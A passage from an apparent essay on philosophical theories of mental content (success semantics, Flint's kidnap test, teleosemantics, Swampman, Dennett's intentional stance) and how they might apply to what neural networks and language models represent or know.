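Even if all your beliefs are true, you may still fail, for example because the cupboard is locked and you never thought about the lock. Whyte answered that anyone who acts also believes that nothing stands in the way, so in this case one of your beliefs was false after all.

Nanay argues that this doesn't work because you can set out for the cupboard without believing that nothing will stop you, as long as you don't believe that something will. People also try things they think might fail. Whyte could instead define the extra belief as whatever it takes to guarantee success, but then the theory would reduce to the claim that actions succeed when everything needed for success is in place.

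Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel, two other defenders of the theory, tried to supply the missing belief in a weaker form. On their view, someone who drinks from a flask implicitly believes that it has no hole, because drinking successfully would justify that conclusion. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, points out that the theory needs a false belief to explain why a drinker fails. Dokic and Engel's view doesn't supply one, because a failed attempt to drink gives nobody a reason to conclude that the flask has no hole.

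Nanay stays closer to Ramsey's original suggestion and applies the theory only to the simple states that directly guide movement, such as whatever guides your hand to a cup. González de Prado Salas argues that ignored obstacles are a problem for this version too. True beliefs do seem to make success more likely over a wide range of actions. That makes success good evidence about what a state represents, but not enough to define what it represents.

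False beliefs can also lead to success. In one of González de Prado Salas's examples, you believe that the four o'clock train leaves at five, but you catch it because your watch is an hour fast. Whyte, like Dokic and Engel, replies that only a true belief would make every action that might follow from it succeed. For example, if you told a friend with an accurate watch to meet you on the five o'clock train, your friend would miss it. This reply works as long as the belief has other uses. If a simple machine only ever used its stored "five" together with its own fast clock, there would be little reason to call the stored number false, because one could just as well say that it correctly represents what the clock will read when the train leaves.

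False alarms are a harder case for equating knowledge with usefulness. Suppose a rabbit runs at every rustle, and one rustle in twenty is a fox. If running uses 1 unit of energy and being caught is as bad as losing 100, the rabbit loses 1 unit per rustle by always running and an average of 5 by staying put. Its alarm state is wrong 95% of the time but well worth having. Success semantics can handle this, because it defines the state's content as whatever would make running worthwhile, which here is a fox. But the state would score highly on a measure of overall benefit, even though it is nearly always mistaken.

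People often explain success by saying that someone was right, for example that she found the biscuits because she knew where they were. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* discusses another objection, Peter Godfrey-Smith's complaint that theories like Whyte's tie content too closely to success to explain it. Such an explanation would be like saying that a pill makes people sleepy because it has the power to make people sleepy. The paper replies that these theories still allow good explanations. One reason to agree is that many other actions help determine what a belief is about, so learning that this particular action succeeded because the belief was true is informative.

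### Flint's kidnap test

Flint came to a similar idea while looking for a definition of knowledge that would work at the level of physics. He describes a computer that scans the sky for a satellite and has only enough power to send it one message. At first the computer has no information about where the satellite is, and its expected performance is fairly good wherever the satellite turns out to be. As it collects observations, it settles on one position. By the time it is ready to transmit, it will succeed if the satellite is there and fail otherwise.

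So as the computer gains knowledge, its performance depends more on how the world is. This is odd, because we usually think knowledge makes us more flexible. Flint's other example is a young adult who leaves a technology-free community and learns to use a search engine. This skill helps them in many situations, but it makes them worse off in any world where search engines give false answers.

Flint turned this into a test. The tester lets a system spend some time in one environment, then "kidnaps" it to a similar one and compares its performance there with how well it would have done if it had been there from the start. The tester repeats this for many environments. The more the kidnapping hurts the system's performance, the more the system had learned about the first environment.

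He applied the test to go-karts. One kart uses a camera to work out the shape of the next turn and plans its steering. A second just bumps along the walls, and a third does the same but saves all its sensor data. Imagine freezing the world just as each kart enters a right turn and replacing it with a left turn. With invented times, the results might look like this:

| Kart | Left turn, approached normally | Left turn, swapped in at the last moment | Time lost |
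|---|---|---|---|
| Models the turn | 6 seconds | 11 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Bumps along walls | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 0 seconds |
| Bumps along walls and records everything | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 0 seconds |

The first kart loses time because it has already begun to steer right. The other two do what they would have done anyway. The third kart has far more information about the track than the first, but the test doesn't count this information, a result that mutual information couldn't provide.

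The test can also detect mistakes. Suppose someone fits the first kart's camera with a mirror, so that it plans for a left turn when it approaches a right one, and vice versa. On an ordinary left turn, it would steer the wrong way and take 11 seconds. If someone replaced the left turn with a right one at the last moment, its mistaken plan would fit, and it would take 6 seconds. Its loss from the swap would be minus 5 seconds, and the negative sign would show that its plans are reliably wrong.

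However, the size of the loss is a poor measure of how much a system knows. A kart that detected the swap sooner would lose less time, even if it knew just as much about the original turn. The test also misses knowledge that applies in both environments. If the first kart knows how its tyres grip the road, it still knows this after the swap. Some things also do worse in a new place without knowing anything in the ordinary sense, such as a plant that has grown towards one window and now faces a wall. Flint might say the plant does know something, given how broadly he uses the word.

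Something like the kidnap test happens to language models all the time, because the world changes after their training data ends. If a country then elects a new president, the model may confidently name the old one, where a model trained later would be right. The error is evidence that training had fitted the first model to the world as it was, but it doesn't show whether the model had more than a stored sentence about the president, since a stored sentence goes out of date in the same way.

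### Information that keeps a system going

The kidnap test needs a measure of performance. For a kart, the obvious one is speed, because its builders want it to be fast. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, tried not to rely on anyone's wishes. They define a system's semantic information as the part of its information about its surroundings that it needs to keep existing.

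The method is to scramble the correlations between a system and its environment and see whether the system becomes less likely to last. Some birds hide food around a forest and remember where they put it. If you moved each bird to a random forest, the birds and forests would be the same, but the birds' memories would no longer match the places around them, and more of the birds would die over the following year. If you swapped rocks between fields, they would crumble no faster. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean would be much the same an hour later. So the birds have information that is valuable to them, while the rocks and hurricanes have almost none.

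To measure this, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use a "viability function" *V*, which is meant to capture how far the system still exists. They choose negative entropy. There are vastly more ways to arrange a bird's atoms into a dead heap than into a living bird, so a system whose state has become very uncertain has probably fallen apart. The value of the information is the difference that scrambling makes after some chosen time:

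Δ*V* = *V*(actual) − *V*(scrambled)

This can be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better with its information scrambled.

They then ask how much of the information matters. Suppose food is in one of two places, and a system knows which. It also has 1,000 bits of information about things that don't affect its survival. Scrambling those 1,000 bits would do it no harm, so only 1 of its 1,001 bits is semantic.

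In a slightly richer simulation, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five places, and the food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent knows exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But it can reach food in the three middle places without moving, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between. These cases have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, which gives about 1.37 bits of semantic information.

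The calculation also determines the semantic content of the agent's state. The state may correspond to the food being in the second place, but its content is only that the food is in one of the middle three. As in Dretske's account of belief, the content comes from leaving out detail, and here the agent's needs determine which detail to leave out.

Under this definition, the recording go-kart's recordings count as knowledge only if they help it survive. Many things that seem to know a lot also count as knowing little. A language model's weights, for example, sit in a file that lasts equally well whether the facts in it are true or false. Counting the company that runs the model as part of the system would connect accuracy to survival, because customers may abandon a model that gets things wrong, but the definition would then measure what keeps the company going.

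### What a capable agent must contain

The kidnap test and the scrambling method both check whether a system's information helps it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind worked in the other direction, from success to information. In *General agents contain world models*, they proved that any agent that does well enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that someone could recover the model just by seeing which actions the agent chooses.

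The theorem applies to a simplified world with a finite number of states, in which the agent always sees which state it is in. The agent has at least two actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. These probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. A world model is an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

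Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the workshop, then press the button, then see the light come on", or a choice between such sequences. The agent must handle goals of up to *n* steps. Its chance of achieving each goal must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance, so *δ* limits how far the agent can fall short.

The proof estimates a probability from the agent's choices. For example, a lever might turn on a green light 80% of the time, though you don't know this. You ask the agent either to press a red button and get at most *k* green lights from 100 pulls, or to press a blue button and get more than *k*. A good agent presses blue if *k* is 60, because getting more than 60 is much easier, and red if *k* is 95. You try every *k* and find that the agent switches at about 80, so you estimate the probability as 80/100. You never have to pull the lever or look inside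 the agent. An imperfect agent may choose badly when the two options are almost equally likely to work, which makes the switching point less exact.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate P̂ is at most:

|P̂ − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

For example, if *P* is 0.8, *n* is 101 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06. For a far worse agent, with a *δ* of 0.9, the limit rises to about 0.18. But if that agent can maintain the same *δ* on goals of 10,001 steps, the limit falls to about 0.02. So an agent that often fails must still contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

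The bound is much weaker for rare events. If *P* is 0.001, the first agent's error could be nearly 0.005, almost five times the true probability. An agent that cares only about the next state needs no model. Richens and colleagues prove that even if it chooses perfectly, its choices may carry no information about the probabilities.

They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests the result doesn't depend on uniformly good performance, although the world was tiny.

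The original proof assumed that the agent never acts at random and sees everything relevant. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions. Agents that act at random still have to learn their environment, but the recovered model is less accurate, and the proof for them requires *δ* below one half. Cifuentes also showed that an agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem's statement required, because goals that offer a choice between two sequences are enough.

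The theorem is strong evidence against the idea that an agent could become broadly capable without learning how its world works, but weaker evidence about representation. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's choices encode a model, which doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows. For example, someone could work out the lever's probability from a table that lists the right button for every *k*, but the table never predicts anything. In this report's terms, the theorem guarantees a record, but not that anything inside the agent uses that record as a model. Researchers can investigate whether something does by intervening on the network.

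The main theorem also recovers the true probabilities, so it can't describe an agent whose model is wrong. Richens and colleagues suggest assuming instead that the agent chooses well by the standards of its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate, but the assumption already presupposes that the agent has a model.

### The sunken chart

Flint abandoned his own proposal because of the sunken chart. Nobody ever acts on the chart, so no performance test can detect it. Yet anyone who had watched the crew at work would have found it strange to deny that they were accumulating knowledge.

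One commenter on Flint's post replied that the same argument applies to the recording go-kart. You could open up the kart and find accurate recordings, and it would be just as strange to deny that they are knowledge merely because the kart never used them. The commenter concluded that people use "contains knowledge" in two senses. In the first, a thing contains knowledge whether or not anyone can extract it, so both the chart and the recordings qualify. In the second, it depends on how easily a particular agent can extract the knowledge. The chart fits this second sense better than the recordings do, because a navigator can use it almost at once, while somebody would have to work out the shape of the track from the kart's raw data.

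The computation needed to use information can determine whether it is useful at all. If a kart reaches a turn in two seconds and its computer needs ten seconds to process the recordings, the recordings can't help the kart on this lap, although they might on the next. The definition of usable information limits the reader's computing power for a similar reason.

Another comment on the post proposes defining knowledge by its possible use. A chart contains knowledge of a coast for a navigator to the extent that the navigator could adapt their steering to the coast by looking at the chart instead of the coast. In practice, changing the chart should change the steering, and having the chart should let the ship reach port from more starting conditions. Seeing the coast should add little for someone who already has the chart, but a lot for someone who doesn't. The comment contrasts the chart with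 10,000 hours of video taken from ships, which would also count, but less, because the navigator would have to watch it before steering by it.

In a comment on Flint's post, John Wentworth describes how economists model information, and their approach fits this well. A medieval smith who can't tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them the same way. A note that identifies the iron gives the smith the option of treating the two kinds differently, even if the smith never does so.

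The sunken chart shows that knowledge doesn't require actual use, though it may still require possible use. It is hard to say how much we may change when we imagine that use. The comment that defines knowledge by possible use suggests moving the chart to the navigator without changing much else. That limit is sensible, because without it we could give the orbiting rock a reader able to decode it. But a navigator on the other side of the world has no use for the chart unless we also change where they want to go, and the comment doesn't solve this problem.

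Whether a structure counts as knowledge also depends on whose knowledge we mean. The chart could help almost any sailor, so we can reasonably call it knowledge, as we do the books in a library. The recordings could help an engineer who removes the drive, but the kart has no part that could steer by them, so it doesn't know the track. Flint's test gives the right answer about the kart and the wrong one about the chart because it applies only to the system that is acting.

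### Whose goals count?

Every account in this section needs a standard of success, and changing the standard can reverse the result. Suppose the recording go-kart's owner built it to survey the track and doesn't care how fast it goes. The kart then succeeds because of its recordings. But with nothing inside it changed, it would now do badly in the kidnap test, because the survey would be wrong if someone swapped the turn after the kart had recorded half of it.

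Richens and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the agent its goals as part of the input. This is reasonable for a system that follows instructions, but it doesn't help with one whose goals nobody knows, the kind that worried Flint.

Success semantics takes its standard of success from desires. This threatens to be circular, because the natural way to define what a desire is for is by what it would bring about if the agent's beliefs were true. Whyte tried to avoid this by starting with basic desires, each of which is, roughly, for whatever would make it go away while strengthening the behaviour that led there, as eating cherries does for a craving for cherries. But someone who wants real cherries might be just as satisfied by a good imitation. Whyte therefore had to add a condition about what would still satisfy them if their senses were better, and critics object that we can't say which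 improvements are relevant without already knowing what the person wants.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert use survival instead, but they acknowledge that the scientist still chooses the viability function. They defend choosing survival because it applies to any physical system and because a system has to exist to achieve almost anything else. They also hope that someone will derive the viability function from the system's own dynamics. A honeybee that stings a bear to protect its hive is an exception, because it achieves something by an act that usually kills it. The bee needs accurate information about where the bear is, but that information harms it by the standard of its own survival. To explain why the sting is a success, we have to look to the earlier colonies that survived because their bees stung.

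## Teleosemantics: content fixed by what a structure was selected for

Teleosemantic theories hold that what a state represents depends on what earlier states of the same type did that explains why the type still exists.

Teleosemantic theories take their notion of a function from biology. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is the heart's function. A heart too damaged to pump still has that function. In the same way, a state can have the function of matching some condition in the world and fail to match it on a particular occasion, in which case the state is wrong. Covariation theories had trouble allowing for this kind of error because of the disjunction problem.

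### Producers and consumers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) sets out the best-known version of teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s. For Millikan, every representation is a message from a producer to a consumer. For example, a beaver that slaps its tail on the water when it notices danger is a producer, and the nearby beavers that dive in response are consumers.

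To find out what the splash means, we look at past occasions when diving at a splash helped beavers survive, and so helped preserve the habit. We then ask what had to be true on those occasions for diving to help in the way it did. There had to be danger at that place and time, so that is the splash's content. If a beaver splashes at a harmless log, the splash is false and the others waste energy diving.

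On Millikan's theory, the signal doesn't have to be reliable. Most splashes could be false alarms, as long as the true ones helped often enough to explain why beavers still dive when they hear one. Dretske's theory of information, by contrast, requires a signal to guarantee what it indicates, at least against a fixed background.

New signals can have content too. A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance whose direction and length vary with the direction and distance of the flowers, and other bees use the dance to find the flowers. Selection favoured a general rule connecting dances to places, so a dance for a spot that no bee has visited before still has definite content. Any theory of content for neural networks must also account for new signals, because networks constantly compute activations that never occurred in training.

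Inside an animal, the producer and the consumer can be parts of the same body, such as the eyes and the muscles. But Millikan also means the theory to cover maps and sentences, and it handles most of the test cases well. People keep drawing charts because charts have guided ships into port by matching the coast. The chart on the sunken ship belongs to this tradition, so it represents the coast even though nobody ever used it. The map that shows a channel where there is a sandbank also belongs to the tradition, so it represents the coast, but falsely. The orbiting rock's traces represent nothing, because nothing ever preserved them for what they did. The go-kart's recordings have no consumer inside the kart, so they don't represent the track for the kart.

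The theory also separates two cases of luck. People use dots on maps to show positions, so a dot that somebody puts on a map at random plausibly has content and happens to be true. It isn't knowledge, because it is true only by luck. The sentence that erosion cut into a stone has no content, so it can't be true or false.

David Papineau, another early defender of teleosemantics, offers the independent account of desires that success semantics needed. He holds that a desire is for whatever effect led evolution or learning to favour desires of that type. He then defines the content of beliefs much as Whyte does. Critics reply that some desires, such as wanting to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, are completely new, so nobody's ancestors benefited from having them. Papineau could answer that such a desire is built from older concepts, each with its own history, but the Stanford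 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this answer still needs working out.

### What the frog gets wrong

Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. Suppose you flick a dark pellet past a frog and it snaps at the pellet. Did the frog's visual state misrepresent the pellet?

Millikan would say that the frog's visual state is wrong when it snaps at a pellet. The tongue-snapping system exists because it fed earlier frogs, which it could do only when there was food in front of them. The state therefore means that there is frog food there, and the pellet isn't food. Karen Neander, who developed a rival version of teleosemantics, would say that the state is correct. A frog's eyes can't detect whether something is nutritious, so evolution can't have selected them for detecting it. It selected them for responding to small, dark, moving things, and the pellet is one. Neander's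 version still allows mistakes. Frogs with certain kinds of brain damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even their own legs, and on her account their visual states are then wrong.

The distinction between the heart's pumping and its thumping doesn't settle the disagreement. The thumping did nothing for our ancestors, but the frog's response to small dark things and the resulting meal both helped its ancestors, because the first led to the second. The history of selection therefore leaves both contents possible, and Millikan and Neander each need a further rule to choose between them. Millikan looks at what the consumer needed to succeed, and Neander looks at what the producer could respond to.

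Paul Pietroski invented a case in which Millikan's rule gives a strange result. Colour-blind creatures called kimu acquire a mutation that lets them detect red and enjoy it. Every morning they climb a hill to see something red. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, although a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach something red. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer that the state means red.

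Millikan accepts the consequence. She asks how a tortoise could represent something as food if a state could represent only what causes it, since nutritional value is invisible. Neander can reply that vision scientists assume animals represent visible features first and work out hidden properties from those. Some philosophers doubt that there is a single right answer about what an animal as simple as a frog represents. One of them, Karl Bergman, compares the uncertainty to ordinary vagueness. That seems reasonable for frogs, but it would be a difficulty for a theory meant to specify exactly what an AI system knows.

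### Learning as well as evolution

A theory that relied on evolution alone would explain little about neural networks. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, allows functions to come from three kinds of history: natural selection, learning from feedback, and an organism's own survival. For example, if a child claps more often because clapping makes a parent smile, then making the parent smile becomes a function of the clapping, whatever evolution may have contributed.

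Shea also requires the system to produce the result robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify. The system must also produce the result through internal states that have a useful relation to the world, such as a correlation.

He illustrates this with a simple machine that moves along a line. One internal number, *r*, tracks its position, and another, *t*, sets its target. The machine computes *t* − *r* and moves until the difference is zero. At first, *t* changes at random from time to time. If the machine stops at a power point and recharges, *t* stays fixed from then on.

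Suppose the power point is at the 7-metre mark, so *t* settles at 7. Reaching that mark is now a function of the machine, because reaching it fixed the target. If a fault later makes *r* read 2 metres too low, the machine stops at the 9-metre mark, where *r* is 7. It has failed because *r* misrepresented its position. Before the machine first recharged, there would have been no good reason to call one stopping place a success and another a failure.

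Christopher Peacocke's example of a useful mistake is harder to deal with. An animal represents a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away, so it runs faster and is more likely to survive. This raises the question of whether the state can be wrong if selection favours it. Shea answers that if the animal uses the state only for running, the state means 30 feet. It could mean 20 feet only if it also had another use, such as aiming stones. Success semantics handled the mistaken belief about the train in much the same way.

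Deliberate design can also supply functions on Shea's account, but these depend on what is in the designer's mind, so they can't explain where content comes from in the first place. Different sources of function can conflict. A rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centres of its brain acquires a function that doesn't help it survive. A network could be in a similar position if training reinforced something its developers never wanted.

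### Why the map is about the territory

Abram Demski, who had suggested building up from mutual information to richer kinds of knowledge, later adopted a version of teleosemantics. In *Teleosemantics!*, he proposes that a symbol means whatever some process has optimized it to reflect accurately. The process could be evolution, a person choosing words or an algorithm adjusting weights.

Demski mainly argues that teleosemantics explains why a map is about the territory and not the other way round. Mutual information can't explain this because it is symmetric. The asymmetry comes from the mapmaker, who changes the map to fit the coast. Similarly, someone making an honest report chooses words to match the facts, even if they could change the facts instead.

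The proposal also allows a belief to be about something it gets entirely wrong. Demski imagines a blindfolded person in Paris who believes they are in London and has a detailed but entirely false picture of the streets around them. If beliefs were about whatever they fitted best, it would be hard to explain why this picture is about the streets around the person. On Demski's view, it is about those streets because the person's brain was trying to match the picture to them.

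The argument about direction works well for maps but less well for plans. Builders make a house fit its blueprint, but the house isn't about the blueprint. Millikan and Shea avoid this problem by recognising a second kind of representation, whose function is to bring a condition about. Demski's definition also refers to an "intended" way of decoding the map, and it isn't obvious what determines this without somebody who already has intentions. Millikan's consumers could determine it, because the right way to decode a map would be the way earlier readers relied on when maps helped them.

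Lies are another difficulty, since a liar doesn't choose words for their accuracy. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman* (2025), Demski suggests that a lie gets its meaning from the wider community, which keeps words accurate by correcting misuse and discouraging lying.

### Swampman and the message in the gas

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and chats with his friends, who notice no difference. Because Swampman has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, most teleosemantic theories imply that he has no beliefs when he appears and that his remarks are neither true nor false.

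Many people find this absurd. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, Teleosemantics and Kind Essences*, presents the general challenge that what a system represents surely depends on how it is built now, not on where it came from.

Papineau's best-known answer to Swampman comes from an earlier paper, *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, which treats teleosemantics as a scientific discovery, like the discovery that water is H₂O. We can imagine another liquid that fills the lakes and quenches thirst without casting doubt on the chemistry of real water. Likewise, teleosemantics is a claim about what representation is in the actual world, which has no Swampmen, so Papineau can admit that Swampman would have beliefs if he existed. Millikan and Neander use the comparison with water more boldly, to argue that Swampman would only seem to have beliefs, just as the imagined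 liquid would only seem to be water.

Papineau's concession is a serious problem for his theory. Peter Schulte points out that if a creature could have beliefs without any history, then having beliefs can't consist in having a history. Peters (2014) argues in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* that one can make the same objection using only real organisms, so saying that Swampman is imaginary wouldn't answer it.

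A better defence is that history is needed to explain mistakes. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes Dretske's example of a storm in a junkyard that assembles a perfect copy of his old car, except that the needle on the "petrol gauge" doesn't move. Nobody made the gauge to measure petrol, so there is nothing it fails to do, even though we are tempted to call it broken.

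Shea makes a similar argument with two machines that come together by chance. One reliably catches moving objects, while the other reliably lets them glance off the edge of its hand. If an accident makes the first machine behave like the second, Shea thinks nothing about the machines' present structure could determine whether it is now making mistakes or succeeding at something new. But if the first machine had learned to catch objects because catching them helped it, we could say that it now fails. He concludes that simple systems like these have no content when they first appear, but start to acquire it as soon as they learn from their surroundings. He doesn't apply this to a whole swamp human, whose conscious thoughts might have content from the start.

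Demski sees a choice between two meanings of "optimized". In the historical sense, some past process must have optimized the thing. In the structural sense, it is enough that we can predict the thing's features well by assuming it serves a purpose. Swampman's brain is optimized only in the structural sense.

The structural option gives Swampman his beliefs, but it also implies that a cloud of gas means something if its particles happen to spell out "1+1=2" for a moment, which presumably happens somewhere in a large enough universe. Under the historical option, neither the gas nor the eroded stone means anything, but Swampman's apparent beliefs don't count as beliefs either, at least until his brain has had time to adjust them to what he sees. Demski considers both options defensible and would mostly be content with the historical one, since Swampman would take a miracle to exist and seems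 unimportant for AI safety.

A commenter on the post suggested a middle way that requires a working producer and consumer but no history. Swampman has both and the gas has neither, which fits most people's intuitions better than either of Demski's options. But this doesn't answer Shea's question about the two machines, because a producer and a consumer can work together as smoothly to miss as to catch.

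### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats gradient descent as a form of artificial selection, in which the function of a set of weights is the part it plays in lowering the loss. The paper also notes an important difference, which is that mutations are random while gradient descent changes weights in a direction already calculated to lower the loss.

This difference probably doesn't matter, because a heart's function depends on why hearts stayed around, and would be the same if the mutations behind them hadn't been random. A bigger obstacle is that training usually involves a single network, with no population and no offspring. Neander's definition of a biological function mentions ancestors and genes, so it can't apply directly to a network. But the philosopher Justin Garson argues that selection can happen without reproduction, as long as a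 process retains some things and not others because of what they do, as may happen with connections in a developing brain.

Gradient descent also differs from ordinary trial and error because it responds to what a small change would do before making it. The first adjustment to a weight therefore can't reward something the weight has already done. Over many thousands of steps, however, a useful structure survives because moving away from it would have made the network's answers worse. Shea's account of learning already covers cases in which a near miss guides the next attempt, so training fits it fairly well.

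In one respect, networks are easier to study than frogs. Biologists can only guess which of a structure's effects evolution favoured, but in a network the chain rule of calculus gives the answer for each training step. Suppose an activation *h* feeds into two later units, *c*₁ and *c*₂, and affects the output only through them. Then

∂*L*/∂*h* = (∂*L*/∂*c*₁)(∂*c*₁/∂*h*) + (∂*L*/∂*c*₂)(∂*c*₂/∂*h*)

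The first term is the effect of *h* on the loss through *c*₁, and the second is its effect through *c*₂. If the first is −3 and the second is 0, all the pressure to increase *h* comes from *c*₁'s use of it. Any effect on *c*₂ is a by-product, like the thumping of the heart. One could estimate which consumer a structure was kept for by adding up these terms over a whole training run, although each term describes only very small changes.

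Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, also stress the importance of consumers. Some researchers have found that different networks develop similar patterns of activation, and have suggested that the networks are converging on a representation of reality. Landau and Keren reply that similarity alone doesn't show what the patterns represent. To find that out, researchers need to identify which parts of the network use the patterns and how that use contributes to the task.

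Even when we know which system uses a structure, what the structure means can remain unclear, as it did with the frog. Suppose a network learns to detect pneumonia from chest scans. Most of the scans that show pneumonia come from one hospital, which prints a small tag in the corner, and one of the network's activations responds to the tag. Training kept this activation because it helped the network answer "pneumonia" correctly. On Millikan's view, the activation plausibly means that the patient has pneumonia, so it is false when a healthy patient's scan has the tag. On Neander's view, it means that the tag is present, so it is true even for that scan, and the error occurs later, when the network treats the tag as a sign of disease.

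Neander's reading is more useful for predicting what the network will do at a hospital that doesn't print tags, while Millikan's explains why the activation is there. A third possibility is that the activation might represent what doctors write, because the loss compares the network's answer with a doctor's label. The same uncertainty affects language models. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses whether functions that involve the world could come from pretraining or only from later feedback.

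Some of what remains in the weights after training has no function. If a weight never affects the loss, its gradient is always zero and plain gradient descent leaves it at its starting value. Functions can also change. A penguin's flippers descend from wings that were selected for flight but no longer have that function, which is why many philosophers emphasise recent selection. Similarly, a structure that began in pretraining could acquire a new content if later training preserved it because of a different use.

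### Copies and coincidences

Companies usually run a model by copying its weights to machines other than those that trained it, so a theory that denied content to copies would deny it to nearly every AI system in use. Teleosemantics doesn't have to deny it. Davidson's Swampman resembles Davidson by pure coincidence, not through copying. Copied weights, by contrast, have the values they have because those values lowered the loss in training, much as your heart has its structure because similar hearts kept your ancestors alive. Shea's definition covers only learning by the system itself, so it would need a small extension to include copies.

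If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the same weights as a trained network, the resulting network would answer every question as the trained one does, and every probe and intervention would give the same result. On the historical view, its activations would still represent nothing. Swampman would soon begin to learn, but this network's weights stay fixed as it runs, so it might never acquire content.

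A randomly generated network could acquire content if people kept it because it worked. Someone who generated random networks and saved only the ones that gave good answers would be selecting them in the ordinary sense. The selection history that fixes content could therefore begin after the weights were complete.

The coincidence is too unlikely to worry about in practice, but it raises a problem for Flint's plan to judge a system by its internals. If teleosemantics is right, examining the weights alone could never be completely conclusive, because two identical networks could differ in what they represent. An examiner would have to infer the history as well. This is usually easy, since nobody knows how to get a working language model without something like training, and developers often keep records of the training.

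### Where the first consumer comes from

Millikan's explanation begins with a state that a consumer already uses. Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that it therefore cannot explain how representation first arises. Wu accepts that natural selection doesn't presuppose representation, and that teleosemantics may well explain what a state represents once a system is organised to use it. But this explanation applies only to states with the right kind of downstream use. If that use must already be sensitive to what the state is about, the theory assumes the representation whose origin it was meant to explain.

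The defender's best reply is that the first uses needn't be sensitive to content. Some sea-floor bacteria contain tiny magnets that turn them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen mud where they thrive. The magnets respond only to a magnetic field, but selection kept them because following the field led the bacteria to the mud. Similarly, at the start of training a network, an activation may correlate weakly with a feature of the input by chance, and a later layer may happen to respond to it. If this lowers the loss slightly, training can strengthen both the activation and the response, even if the later layer was not sensitive to the activation's content at first.

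Wu could fairly answer that such cases fall outside the argument, which concerns states that a system can reason with and combine, and whose errors count as failures within the system's own organisation, not just to an observer. A bacterium's magnet meets none of these conditions, and Tyler Burge, another critic, complains that teleosemantics is too generous in counting such simple devices as representing anything. The gradual story explains how a network could come to have states with functions, but not when, if ever, those states become beliefs.

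## Interpretationism: belief as the best reading of behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well enough, whatever its internal structure and however it came to exist. They take as support the fact that people successfully attributed beliefs to one another for thousands of years before anyone knew about neurons. On this view, Swampman has beliefs from the start, and so does the network whose weights came from a random number generator, provided it behaves like the trained one.

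### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known version in *True Believers* (1981). He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, you use its composition and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume that it works as designed, so you can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. From the intentional stance, you work out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its situation. You then predict that it will do whatever makes sense in light of those beliefs and desires.

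Dennett imagines an observer who hears a woman answer the phone. She repeats the caller's news, that he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. The observer predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian who knew the position of every particle could predict the same thing, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the route. The Martian would also miss the real pattern shared by the countless physically different ways to order 500 shares in a company, all of which affect the market in the same way. That pattern shows up only when you describe people as wanting and believing things. This is the best argument for attributing beliefs before finding any inner structure, since two people might store the same belief quite differently.

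On this view, something counts as a believer only if describing it as having beliefs helps us predict its behaviour. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room, which we could describe as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but we already knew that lecterns stay put and chose the beliefs to fit, so the description adds no predictive power.

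A thermostat is a less clear case. Dennett is willing to attribute a few minimal beliefs to it. However, the same device could regulate the amount of water in a tank, so there is little reason to say that its beliefs are about heat. If you gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would fit fewer other roles, and you could say more exactly what its beliefs were about. Dennett sees no point in this progression at which real belief begins. Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, is stricter, and sees no use in attributing beliefs to a thermostat when a mechanical explanation already accounts for its behaviour.

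### The principle of charity

The intentional stance relies on the principle of charity, the assumption that whoever you are interpreting is mostly right and reasonable. Donald Davidson argued that nobody could interpret a stranger without it. If a stranger says "Es regnet" whenever it rains, you would guess that the words mean that it is raining. But they could mean that the sun is shining, if the stranger is always wrong about the weather. To rule this out, you have to assume that people are usually right about such things.

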